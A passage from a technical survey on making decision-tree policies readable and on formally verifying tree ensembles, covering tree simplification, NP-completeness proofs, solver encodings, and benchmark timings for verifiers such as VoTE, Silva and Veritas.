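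To measure the loss, it runs Storm, a model checker, on the whole tree. Storm relates each state's chance of success to the chances of the states that can follow it, so the work depends on the number of states, not the number of leaf sequences. This makes an exhaustive check over time practical for models with a few hundred thousand states, but ten variables with ten values each would give ten billion states.

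The table gives the number of nodes in the trees, counting both tests and leaves.

| System | dtControl 2 | dtControl 2+ε | Loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crossing a small grid on a hillside | 33 | 21 | none |
| The same robot | 33 | 5 | 0.001 |
| Two stations sharing a network | 125 | 5 | 0.000001 |
| The same stations | 125 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Five processes competing for a shared resource | 171,373 | 1 | none |

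With its five-node tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right, then down. This plan isn't quite optimal, because the robot can slip downhill into an obstacle on the way up.

The last row is the most surprising, because one rule about one process is enough to guarantee success and the other choices don't matter. The tree has 171,373 nodes and recorded an arbitrary choice for each state. At ten seconds a leaf, a reviewer would have spent about 30 working days going through its 85,687 leaves, looking for reasons behind those choices. For another model, in which ten processes pass tokens around a ring, dtControl 2 gave a tree of 1,317 nodes. Every possible schedule succeeds there, so the new program had no rows left to put in a tree.

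Kinská and colleagues tested 38 models, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. They count a tree of at most 15 nodes, or 8 leaves, as explainable, which is within the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested on readers. Kinská's group got trees of this size for 15 models with no loss allowed, 28 with a loss of 0.000001 and 30 with a loss of 0.01. Part of the increase from 15 to 28 comes from models where the program failed with no loss allowed, because rounding errors had made the supposedly optimal controller slightly worse than optimal. The counts use the best of 12 configurations for each model.

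There are two reasons to be cautious about the small trees. First, the guarantee covers only a system that starts in its specified initial state. If a fault puts the system into a state that the program removed from the table, the tree still gives an action, but that action is not guaranteed to be good. Second, a loss of 0.01 is negligible for a robot that already fails one time in five, but it could turn a controller that never fails into one that fails once in a hundred runs. An engineer can set ε much lower, and the results for 0.000001 suggest that this makes the trees only slightly larger.

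### Searching for small policies and pruning large ones

VIPER and dtControl both start from a good policy and look for a tree that resembles it. A small tree can waste its few tests on copying decisions that hardly affect the result, so it may do better with a different strategy. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches directly for the best tree of a fixed depth. An earlier method of this kind, OMDT, put the whole system and the tree into one optimisation problem. It took hours to beat VIPER on a model of tic-tac-toe. Xiong and colleagues put OMDT's limit at about 10,000 states and a depth of 5 to 7, while Kinská and colleagues write that it doesn't scale beyond depth 3.

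SPOT alternates between calculating how well the current tree does from each state and finding the tree that makes the best next move given those values. The second step separates by state, so the solver only has to search over the tests and leaf actions and can work in parallel. Xiong and colleagues report that SPOT runs about ten times faster than earlier methods. They prove that each step of the search is optimal, but this doesn't guarantee that the final tree is the best of its size.

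Pruning instead makes the tree smaller. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) trained trees of up to 1,024 leaves to imitate neural networks on simulated control tasks. On a task of driving a car up a hill, the tree stopped growing at 340 leaves even with a limit of 2,048. But on the simple task of balancing a pole, the tree grew far larger than necessary. On two walking and running tasks, 1,024 leaves were too few, and the trees earned 46% and 56% of the networks' rewards.

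The pruning method counts how often the policy visits each node and removes the least visited ones. After each removal it runs the policy again and keeps the change if the reward has not dropped too far. On a simulated spacecraft landing, this cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. An intermediate tree with 116 leaves averaged only 137.9, and rewards varied so much between runs that small differences mean little.

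Ringer and Tokic check each pruned tree by running it, whereas dtControl 2+ε computes the loss over all states. This difference matters most for rare events. A branch that handles an engine failure might be used once in ten thousand landings, so its visit count is close to zero and removing it barely changes the average reward. Ringer and Tokic note that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but their reward test protects only those that affect the runs they measure. Checking the pruned tree with a verifier could avoid this problem, if a model of the system exists.

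### Reading part of a tree that is too large to read

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2024) describes VIPER's trees as explainable but not interpretable when they are deep, because the rules behind an action can always be computed, but not by a person unaided. This seems too strong for a single action, but it is right about the whole policy. A tree with just under 1,000 nodes has up to 500 leaves, about 30 times as many as the diabetes tree that Bastani's earlier study showed to graduate students. Trees become too large for people to review long before the leaf-by-leaf check becomes slow.

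The check can't replace a reader who notices a fault nobody thought to look for, as in that diabetes tree. But the program can help a person read selectively, because the same intersection that proves a requirement also finds the leaves relevant to a question. Suppose a full tree of depth 20 tests each of 20 yes-or-no features once on every path. If a doctor fixes 15 of the features to describe one kind of patient, 2^5 = 32 leaves remain, which take about five minutes to read. There are 32,768 ways to set those 15 features, so the doctor would still have to choose which patients to ask about.

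## Why is it hard to prove something about a sum of trees?

An ensemble's output depends on one leaf from every tree, so a verifier has to check combinations of leaves instead of single leaves. A combination can occur only if the boxes of all its leaves overlap.

In the loan example, two of the nine pairs of leaves are impossible. The first would require an income both below 3 and at least 4, and the second a debt both below 2 and at least 3.

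Replacing each leaf of Tree 1 with a copy of Tree 2 and adding the outputs would turn the two trees into one. The combined tree has depth 4 and nine leaves, two of which no applicant can reach, and the leaf-by-leaf check works on it. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) gives this construction for any number of trees. The combined tree's depth is the sum of the original trees' depths, so 1,000 trees of depth 6 become one tree of depth 6,000. It can have up to 2^6000 leaves, a number with 1,807 digits.

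Many of these combinations can't occur, because the trees test the same features. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, conjectured that in practical applications a program could go through the rest in reasonable time. That works for some ensembles, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that any method is fast on all of them.

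### What "NP-complete" means

Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which anyone can quickly check a "yes", given the right evidence. The question "Does any possible applicant get a positive score from this ensemble?" is in NP because, given such an applicant, anyone can quickly check the score by running the applicant through all the trees.

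A problem in NP is NP-complete if one can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, and most computer scientists expect that none does.

To show that a problem in NP is NP-complete, it is enough to translate one known NP-complete problem into it. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) does this for tree ensembles with 3-SAT, a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions joined by "or". Each condition requires one yes-or-no variable to be true, or requires it to be false. The question is whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true.

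### Turning the puzzle into an ensemble

Take a puzzle with three clauses:

1. a or b or c
2. not a, or b, or c
3. a, or not b, or not c

The ensemble has one feature for each variable, and a value above 0.5 means "true". It has one tree for each clause. The tree for clause 1 tests a, then b, then c, and outputs +1 if any of them is true. Only the path on which all three tests fail makes the clause false, and its leaf outputs −3, the negative of the number of clauses. The other two trees work the same way.

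| a | b | c | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| true | false | false | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| false | true | true | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| true | true | false | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

The same holds for any number of clauses m. If all clauses are true, the sum is m. If any clause is false, its tree outputs −m, the other trees add at most m − 1, and the sum is at most −1. So the ensemble gives a positive sum for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The translation takes time proportional to the length of the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every ensemble would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible settings.

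Every tree in this construction has four leaves, and a person could read each one in seconds. The only hard part is finding an input that suits all the trees at once.

### Simpler trees are not enough

Mišić (2017), in *Optimization of Tree Ensembles*, proved that finding the input that gives an ensemble its highest output is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems), even with shallower trees of at most two tests. His proof uses a puzzle that is like placing as few guards as possible in a museum's rooms so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end. For each room, a tree outputs −1 if the room has a guard. For each corridor, a tree tests the two rooms at its ends and outputs a large penalty if neither has a guard. The highest possible sum is then minus the smallest number of guards needed.

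The problem is also hard without the large negative outputs in these proofs. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* uses a forest in which every tree casts one vote, "true" or "false". The forest has one tree for each of the k clauses of a 3-SAT puzzle, plus k − 1 trees that always vote "false". "True" wins the majority only if all k clause trees vote for it, so proving something about a majority vote is as hard as proving something about a sum of scores.

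Trees of depth one are easier when each feature has its own limit, such as when income and debt may each change by up to $5,000, because a program can pick the best value of each feature separately. If the changes share one limit, the program has to choose how to divide it among the features. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that this version is NP-complete even for depth-one trees, by translating into it the knapsack problem of fitting the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends this hardness result to ensembles trained with restrictions meant to make them easier to check.

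### What the result leaves open

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so the ensembles produced by standard training might still be easy to handle in practice, as Kantchelian and colleagues pointed out. Their solver worked on ordinary boosted trees, but it was still running after a day on a model they had trained to resist small changes to the input.

The proof also explains why one of the two possible answers is much easier for a lender to check than the other. If a verifier returns a counterexample, the lender can run that applicant through the model and see the wrong decision. If it reports that no counterexample exists, nobody knows how to give a short proof of that for every ensemble, so the lender may have to trust the software or work through a very long record of its steps.

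### Leaves as points in a graph

Chen and colleagues' method for single trees measures the distance to each leaf. For an ensemble, they build a graph in which each leaf is a node and a line joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Boxes from the same tree never overlap, so lines join only leaves of different trees. The graph of the loan example has six nodes and seven lines.

A clique is a set of nodes in which every node has a line to every other. Chen and colleagues prove that a combination of leaves can occur exactly when its leaves form a clique with one leaf from each tree. If the leaves share an input, every two of them clearly overlap. The harder direction is to show that if every two of the boxes overlap, some input lies in all of them.

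For a single feature, such as income, each box covers a range of values. Any two of these ranges overlap, so they all extend past the highest starting value, which therefore lies in every range. The same argument gives a shared value for debt and for every other feature. Together these values describe an input that lies in all the boxes.

This depends on each test using a single feature. If a test could combine income and debt, the regions could be slanted, and slanted regions can all overlap in pairs without sharing a common point. Three thin strips along the sides of a triangle overlap in pairs near its corners, but no point lies in all three.

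A program can therefore find out which combinations are possible by checking only pairs of leaves. For 1,000 trees of depth 6, there are at most about 2 billion pairs, which a computer can check in a few minutes. The slow part is finding out whether any clique has a sum on the wrong side of the cut-off.

### Two limits on the number of combinations

Let K be the number of trees, n the largest number of leaves in a tree, d the number of features, and m = K × n the number of leaves in the whole graph. Chen and colleagues show that exact checking takes time of at most

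O(n^K) or O((2m)^d), whichever is smaller.

The O means "up to a constant factor". The bound n^K comes from choosing one of up to n leaves in each of K trees. The other bound comes from a theorem about graphs of overlapping boxes. The rough argument is that the inputs that reach a given combination of leaves form a box. In each feature, the lower end of this box is the lower end of one of the leaves, so it has at most m possible values, and the box has at most m^d possible lower corners. Two combinations can't share a lower corner, because an input there would reach both. The published bound has 2m instead of m.

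The table gives both bounds without the constant factors.

| Ensemble | n^K | (2m)^d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trees of 3 leaves, 2 features | 9 | 144 |
| 3 trees of 64 leaves, 20 features | 262,144 | about 10^52 |
| 1,000 trees of 64 leaves, 2 features | about 10^1806 | about 16 billion |
| 1,000 trees of 64 leaves, 20 features | about 10^1806 | about 10^102 |

So exact checking is certain to be manageable if there are only a few trees or only a few features. A lender with two features could check a thousand trees. This doesn't contradict the proof of NP-completeness, because the ensemble for a puzzle needs one feature for every variable. But each extra feature multiplies the second bound by 128,000 in an ensemble of this size, and most real models have both many trees and many features. The number of combinations that occur may be much lower than either bound.

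Verifiers try to answer a question without checking all these combinations. They pass it to a general solver, split the input space until simple bounds are enough, or search the most promising combinations first.

### Handing the question to a solver

Kantchelian and colleagues write the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the lender requires that everyone with a debt below 2 gets a loan, the solver searches for an applicant with a debt below 2 whom the ensemble refuses.

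Four variables represent the tests. The variable i₃ is 1 if the applicant's income is below 3 and 0 otherwise. Likewise, i₄ represents an income below 4, and d₂ and d₃ represent a debt below 2 and below 3. Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the applicant reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. These are a₁, a₂ and a₃ for Tree 1 and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for Tree 2, in the order of the original table of leaves.

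| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i₃ ≤ i₄ and d₂ ≤ d₃ | An income below 3 is also below 4, and a debt below 2 is also below 3 |
| a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 1 | The applicant reaches one leaf in each tree |
| a₁ = i₃, a₂ ≤ d₂, a₃ ≤ 1 − d₂ | The leaf in Tree 1 agrees with the tests |
| b₁ = 1 − i₄, b₂ ≤ d₃, b₃ ≤ 1 − d₃ | The leaf in Tree 2 agrees with the tests |
| d₂ = 1 | The applicant's debt is below 2 |
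| −a₁ + 2a₂ − 3a₃ + b₁ + 2b₂ − 2b₃ ≤ 0 | The lender refuses the loan |

With d₂ = 1, the constraints require d₃ = 1 and rule out the leaves a₃ and b₃. The sum then simplifies to 3 − 3i₃ + i₄. It could be 0 only if i₃ = 1 and i₄ = 0, which would mean an income below 3 but not below 4, and the first constraint rules that out. The lowest possible sum is therefore 1, so no applicant breaks the requirement.

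A solver would first let the yes-or-no variables take fractions such as 0.4, which makes the problem much easier. The lowest sum with fractions can't be above the true lowest sum, so if it is positive, the proof is complete. In this example it is 1. If it isn't positive, the solver fixes one variable at 0, then at 1, and repeats the process for each case. Large ensembles usually need many such cases. Chen and colleagues tried allowing fractions without splitting into cases on nine ordinary boosted models. On average, the largest change this method could prove harmless was less than a third of the true limit.

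The encoding grows linearly with the size of the model. A thousand trees of depth 6 have up to 63,000 tests, and Kantchelian and colleagues use one variable for all copies of the same test. The same program can find the smallest change that alters a decision, because the distance can also be written as a weighted sum of the test variables. Constraints can also express facts about the features. If three features represent "employed", "self-employed" and "retired", an equation can require exactly one of them to be true, so the solver never returns an applicant with more than one status.

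Mišić uses a similar encoding to choose the best input, such as a drug compound or a set of supermarket prices. He also gives a version that takes less computation because it cuts off every tree at a chosen depth. Its answer is never below the ensemble's true maximum and gets closer to it as that depth increases.

Other verifiers rely mostly on general SMT solvers, which look for a solution to a logical formula that contains arithmetic statements such as "income < 3". Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe two of these verifiers. VeriGB, by Einziger and colleagues, arranges the formula so that it can look for different counterexamples in parallel. A verifier from Devos's group divides the input space into regions and runs the solver separately on each.

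### Bounding the sum and splitting the region

VoTE, the verifier that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built, uses the tree structure directly. Applied to the requirement that everyone with a debt below 2 gets a loan, it begins with a rough bound on the score. In this region, Tree 1 gives −1 or +2, and Tree 2 gives +1 or +2. Adding the lowest outputs gives

−1 + 1 = 0.

The true lowest score is therefore 0 or more. This doesn't prove the requirement, because a score of 0 would be a refusal. But it isn't a counterexample either, because the −1 requires an income below 3 and the +1 requires an income of 4 or more, so no single income can give both.

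VoTE now splits the region by the leaves of one tree. With Tree 1, this gives two smaller regions.

| Region | Tree 1 | Possible outputs of Tree 2 | Lowest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 3, debt below 2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Income 3 or more, debt below 2 | +2 | +1 or +2 | +3 |

In the upper row, Tree 2's leaf for incomes of 4 or more no longer overlaps the region, so its +1 no longer counts. The lowest sum over both regions is +1, which proves the requirement for every possible applicant with a debt below 2.

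The same procedure finds counterexamples. Suppose the lender wants to approve everyone with a debt below 3. The bounds for this region run from −2 to +4, so they don't show whether everyone in it is approved. After a split by Tree 1, the region with an income of 3 or more and a debt from 2 to below 3 has sums between −2 and −1. Every applicant there, including B, is a counterexample, and VoTE finds this without splitting by Tree 2.

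For any ensemble, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani give the procedure as follows:

1. Bound the ensemble's output over the region.
2. Ask a small separate program, the property checker, whether the bounds prove the requirement, disprove it or leave it open.
3. If it is open, pick a tree that hasn't yet divided the region, split the region by that tree's leaves, and repeat for each part.

Once VoTE has processed every tree, the output in each part of the input space is a single known value, so the answer is always definite. Ideally, most parts are settled long before that. Because the property checker is separate, one can change the requirement without changing the rest of VoTE. VoTE works through one branch of cases at a time, so the memory it needs grows only in proportion to the number of trees, though the running time can still grow exponentially.

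The order of the splits can affect the running time but not the answer. In their 2019 paper, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani made VoTE first follow the side of each test that contains fewer points, because this tends to reveal impossible combinations earlier.

Adding the minimums takes little computation, since a program only has to look at each leaf once. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prove that the bounds are sound, meaning the true output never falls outside them. But the bounds tend to get looser as the number of trees grows, because different trees reach their minimums in different parts of the region.

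### Silva and the merging of trees

Silva, from Ranzato and Zanella's *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2020), also bounds and splits. It represents a region by a box, finds the leaves in each tree that the box overlaps, and computes a range of scores for each class. A class drops out if its highest score is below the lowest score of another class. In one of their examples, four classes have scores of 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7, and 1 to 4, so the second and fourth drop out, leaving the first and third. If only one class remains, the decision is the same throughout the region.

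If more than one class remains, Silva has to look at combinations of leaves. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) explains that Silva stacks the trees into a single tree, as in the construction with copies of Tree 2, and uses several strategies to avoid exploring most of it. This can take a lot of memory. In one experiment in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), Silva left 168 images of handwritten digits undecided even with 100 GB of memory.

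Ranzato and Zanella wanted a method that could also handle other kinds of tests. Boxes represent tests on one feature exactly. For a test such as "income minus debt is at most 3", one could instead use octagons, whose sides can also run diagonally. When the shapes match the tests exactly, Silva's method is complete, which means it can prove every true claim of this kind, given enough time and memory. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes both VoTE and Silva as complete. It also covers a method that converts the trees and the allowed changes into a small computer program and analyses that. This method isn't complete, so it may fail to prove a true claim.

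Chen and colleagues merge trees instead of splitting the region. Merging the two loan trees gives seven boxes, each with its own sum, and the smallest sum is the exact minimum. For a large ensemble, their program merges the trees in small groups, often of two, and adds the lowest sums from each group to get a lower bound. Merging the groups in further rounds gives tighter bounds, and the program can stop after any round and keep the bound it has. For 1,000 trees merged in pairs, 10 rounds would give the exact answer, but the later rounds usually take too much computation.

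Rounding can matter for all these methods when a score is very close to the cut-off. VoTE's 2019 version uses 32-bit numbers and adds the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees, to match the training software it supports. Another program might divide each output first and get a slightly different total. A lender should therefore check that the verifier and the deployed model calculate scores the same way.

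### Searching the best combinations first

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, turn the question into a search for the highest possible score. Their program, Veritas, builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. For every partial combination, it adds the outputs of the leaves chosen so far to the highest output each remaining tree could still give, counting only leaves that overlap those already chosen. The total is an upper limit on the score the combination can reach, and Veritas always extends the combination with the highest limit.

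Suppose the lender requires that nobody with a debt of 2 or more gets a loan, and uses Veritas to look for the highest score among applicants with that much debt. Before Veritas has chosen any leaves, its upper limit on the score is −1 + 2 = +1.

| Leaves chosen | Outputs so far | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1: income below 3 | −1 | −1 + 2 = +1 |
| Tree 1: income 3 or more, debt 2 or more | −3 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
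| Tree 1: income below 3; Tree 2: income below 4, debt below 3 | −1 + 2 | +1 |
| Tree 1: income below 3; Tree 2: income below 4, debt 3 or more | −1 − 2 | −3 |

Veritas next extends the combination in the top row because it has the highest limit, which produces the two combinations at the bottom. One of them is complete and has a score of +1. No other combination can score higher, so +1 is the maximum and the requirement fails. Applicant A, with an income of 2 and a debt of 2.5, is a counterexample. Veritas never had to extend the combination with a limit of −1.

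The method always finds the true maximum if it has time to finish, because the limits are never too low. If it has to stop early, the highest remaining limit is still an upper bound on every score in the region. A bound of 0 or below proves that nobody there gets a loan.

To get a lower bound as well, Veritas can give less weight to the outputs that the remaining trees might add. The search then favours combinations that are already nearly complete and finds actual inputs sooner. These may not have the highest score, but the maximum must be at least as high as any of their scores. Veritas gradually restores the full weight, reusing the earlier work. A lender who stops the search might learn that nobody in a region scores above 3.1 and that one applicant scores 2.8.

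Devos and colleagues contrast this with merging, where each round is a large step and a program may run out of time or memory partway through. Merging also doesn't produce a concrete input unless it runs to the end. Veritas takes many small steps, but the problem is still NP-complete, so its two bounds may remain far apart on a difficult ensemble.

Veritas also handles fewer kinds of requirements than a general solver. According to *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, its version for models with several classes accepts only box constraints, which limit each feature separately. A lender could use a box to check everyone with an income above 5 and a debt below 2, but to check everyone whose debt is less than half their income, the lender would have to split that group into many boxes or use a general solver.

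## How many trees can verifiers handle when they check the surroundings of one input?

Most published timings for tree verifiers concern local robustness. For an input x and a largest permitted change ε, a model with decision function f is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every feature i.

In the loan example, applicant A has an income of 2 and a debt of 2.5, and the two trees approve the loan with a combined score of +1. If ε is 0.4, or $4,000, A's income can range from 1.6 to 2.4 and the debt from 2.1 to 2.9. The score is +1 throughout, so the approval is robust. If ε is 0.5, the debt can reach 3, where the score falls to −3 and the lender refuses the loan.

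Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also require the decision to be correct. Without that condition, a model that refused everybody would be perfectly robust.

Local robustness is popular partly because anyone with a test set can ask whether small changes to the inputs alter the decisions, even without knowing the subject. Researchers had also shown that changes too small for a person to notice could alter the output of neural networks, and later that tree ensembles had the same weakness. The check also gives a convenient summary, verified accuracy, which is the share of test cases that the model gets right and for which the verifier proves that no change up to ε alters the decision.

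Checking the surroundings of one input is one of the easier verification tasks, because the verifier can discard every leaf whose box lies further than ε from the input. Few leaves remain when ε is small.

### Two verifiers on handwritten digits

In 2021 Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani compared VoTE with Ranzato and Zanella's Silva, using the same models, images and time limit for both programs, which an earlier comparison had not done. The models classified 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Each pixel could change by one grey level out of 256, a difference too small to see, and each program had 60 seconds per image. The table gives the total time on one processor core for the test set of roughly 10,000 images.

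| Model | Trees | Depth | VoTE: time | VoTE: unsolved | Silva: time | Silva: unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 5 | 3 s | 0 | 7 s | 0 |
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 21 s | 0 | 51 s | 0 |
| Random forest | 50 | 5 | 1,234 s | 6 | 1,680 s | 9 |
| Random forest | 50 | 10 | 4,101 s | 20 | 6,664 s | 33 |
| Random forest | 75 | 5 | 7,860 s | 84 | 9,710 s | 91 |
| Boosted trees | 75 | 10 | 8 s | 0 | 10 s | 0 |
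| Boosted trees | 100 | 10 | 83 s | 0 | 136 s | 0 |
| Boosted trees | 150 | 10 | 6,795 s | 68 | 7,745 s | 73 |

Both programs solved every image for the forests of 25 trees. Going from 25 to 50 trees of depth 5 made VoTE about 400 times slower, and with 75 trees it ran out of time on 84 images, about 0.8% of the test set. Boosted models could be larger before VoTE ran out of time. It needed less than a hundredth of a second per image for 100 boosted trees of depth 10, but with 150 trees it left 68 images unsolved, about 0.7%.

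The time per image varied widely. If each of those 68 images used its full minute, they took 4,080 of the 6,795 seconds, and the other images averaged about a quarter of a second. The measured times also understate the growth, since we don't know how long the unsolved images would have taken without the time limit.

The two programs differed more in memory than in speed. On the largest forest, Silva used 51 gigabytes and VoTE used 68 megabytes. Because VoTE uses so little memory, it can check many images in parallel, and using 32 cores cut its time on that forest from 7,860 seconds to 296.

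Devos and colleagues describe a change of one grey level as the easiest case. On a different boosted digit model, Chen and colleagues found that the smallest change that altered the label averaged 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly three grey levels. To measure that distance, a verifier has to search further from the image than VoTE and Silva did.

### Finding the smallest change that matters

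For this harder question, Chen and colleagues timed the exact mixed-integer program from Kantchelian's group and their own merging method, stopped early. The merging method returns a distance proven safe, which may be shorter than the true one. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. The table shows averages per input for six ordinary boosted models, taken over 500 inputs, or 50 where the exact program was very slow.

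| Task | Features | Trees | Depth | Exact distance: time | Proved distance: time | Proved as share of exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 5 | 0.06 s | 0.02 s | 86% |
| Spam web pages | 254 | 100 | 8 | 47 s | 0.4 s | 66% |
| Telling a 2 from a 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 4 | 23 s | 0.6 s | 81% |
| All ten digits | 784 | 200 | 8 | 6 min | 5 s | 100% |
| Clothing images | 784 | 200 | 8 | 19 min | 12 s | 86% |
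| Particle collisions | 28 | 300 | 8 | 68 min | 1.3 s | 79% |

Finding the exact distance for 10,000 particle collisions, at 68 minutes each, would take more than 15 months on the same machine. The faster method would need under four hours. It proved that changes of up to 0.0022 in every feature were harmless, while the true limit was 0.0028. The faster method can underestimate a model's robustness but never overestimates it.

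The 1,000-tree model is the largest here and among the quicker ones to check. Its trees have at most 16 leaves each, and it distinguishes only two digits. A report that a verifier "handles 1,000 trees" therefore means little without the trees' depth and the task.

Veritas, the search program by Devos and colleagues, comes closer to the exact distance than merging does. They trained a boosted digit model of 50 trees of depth 5, with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each digit. For 1,260 pairs of an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that made the model prefer the wrong label. Each search had ten steps, and each step tried a new value of ε for at most ten seconds.

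Pixels take whole-number values, so Veritas could settle a case by finding a counterexample at one distance and proving that none existed at any smaller whole-number distance. It did this for 99% of the pairs. It proved a longer distance than merging did in 15.5% of them and the same distance in the rest. Each search covers one wrong label, so a verifier has to rule out all nine to prove that an image keeps its label.

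Devos and colleagues also set harder problems, in which random limits on the features left between 10% and nearly all of the leaves reachable. These regions can be far larger than the surroundings of one input. The boosted models had 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8, and Veritas had 30 seconds to find the highest score in the region. When it could not finish, they measured the gap between its bounds,

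(upper bound − lower bound) / upper bound.

On three of the four data sets, the gap was at most 50% in more than 95% of the problems. On the fourth, about particle collisions, this was true of 69% of the problems. With merging, the gap was that small in only 3% to 11%. Gaps grew with both the number of trees and their depth.

Whether a gap of 50% is small enough depends on the cut-off. If Veritas bounds the highest score in a region between 5 and 10, a lender who approves scores above 0 knows that some applicant in the region would get a loan, but a lender who approves only scores above 7 can't tell whether any would.

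### Forests and boosted trees in 2025

More recent timings come from Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. They solved Chen and colleagues' exact formulation with the open-source solver SCIP on six data sets, which included credit records, payment fraud and malware. They wanted to find out how much of the time needed to produce a robust model goes into checking it, not to build a faster verifier.

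Their first experiment used random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9. For each forest, they searched for the ε that would remove about a tenth of its accuracy, which required running the solver on the test set repeatedly. Solving time grew "exponentially or with some large polynomial" in both depth and number of trees. Using a tenth as many trees reduced the work by a factor of between 10 and more than 1,000.

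We can't tell from the results over this range whether verification time grows exponentially with the number of trees. If ten times the trees take 1,000 times as long, the time could be growing with the cube of the number of trees, which would be much less discouraging. VoTE's time grew far faster than that, from 3 to 1,234 seconds when the number of trees doubled. But Gerlach and colleagues used a different solver and different data, and nobody can safely extrapolate from 125 trees to 1,000.

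The second experiment used models trained in eight ways, six of them designed to resist small changes to the input, and each tuned for accuracy and robustness. Checking a whole test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the data set. On a single data set, the slowest kind of model took roughly a hundred times as long as the fastest. Ordinary boosted trees were among the fastest, and most forests took about ten times as long.

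This agrees with the digit results, where VoTE took 83 seconds to solve 100 boosted trees of depth 10 but 4,101 seconds for a forest of 50 trees. One plausible reason is that later trees in a boosted model tend to make small corrections, so the output is only slightly uncertain before the verifier determines which of their leaves apply. Every tree in a forest has the same weight, so each unexamined tree adds as much uncertainty as any other.

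Other explanations are possible. Tuning gave the models different depths and numbers of trees, and Gerlach and colleagues could not separate the effect of these differences from that of the training method. Their boosted trees were also less robust on several data sets, and a verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. On the fraud data, ordinary forests classified 77% of cases correctly, but only 10% stayed correct under a change of about 0.00015 in every feature. For ordinary boosted trees, the figures were 76% and 3%.

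The boosted digit models came from CatBoost, a program that by default uses the same test across a whole level of a tree. A CatBoost tree of depth 10 therefore has only ten different tests, although it can have 1,024 leaves. A forest tree of that depth can have up to 1,023 different tests.

### Proving that one change would help

*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) reports a much faster check, but of a different claim, that a rejected person has a way to reverse the decision. The paper describes a method for training boosted models that leave people such a way, and a program that checks for one. The program looks for a change that the model would approve and that keeps the total effort across features within a budget. The experiments measure effort as the change in a person's percentile rank, as a fraction, so going from the median income to the 60th percentile counts as 0.1.

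The program goes through the trees once. In each tree, it picks the branch with the best guaranteed output among those the person can still reach within the budget. It adds that output to a running total and from then on considers only changes that stay in the chosen branch. If the final total is positive, it has found a change that reverses the decision.

Applicant B has an income of 3.5 and a debt of 2.5, and the lender refused the loan with a score of −1. Suppose B's income can only rise, B's debt can only fall, and the changes can total at most $10,000. If the program chooses only between the two sides of each tree's first test, it has to take "income 3 or more" in Tree 1, where the lowest output B can still get is −3. Tree 2 gives at least +2, so the guaranteed total is −1 and the program certifies nothing.

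But B could repay a little over $5,000 and get the loan with a score of +4. The program finds this if it chooses among branches two tests deep, because it can then pick the leaf for a debt below 2 in Tree 1. Looking deeper takes more time and can also go wrong, because each choice limits the options in later trees. Hossain and colleagues use a depth of one.

The program ran on XGBoost and LightGBM models of up to 1,000 trees and took a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person. Training stopped early when accuracy no longer improved, so some of the models may have been much smaller than 1,000 trees. The program certified a change for between 0.1% and 23% of rejected people, depending on the data and budget. A heuristic search, which tries many changes and keeps those that work, found one for 9% to 73% and took 41.6 milliseconds.

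Hossain and colleagues point out that their claim is the reverse of a robustness claim. They need one change that the model approves, while a robustness proof has to rule out every change that would alter the decision. These millisecond times therefore don't show that local robustness has become easy to verify. When their fast program fails to certify a person, it hasn't proved that the person is stuck or that the refusal is robust.

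They also used an exact program that can prove a refusal is robust, at least against the changes a person is able to make. It took between 0.9 and 4.1 seconds per person in the runs they timed. In a separate test on 384 models, each with 100 trees of depth 8, from four data sets, the program had a limit of 20 seconds per person and ran out of time for only one of 35,009 rejected people.

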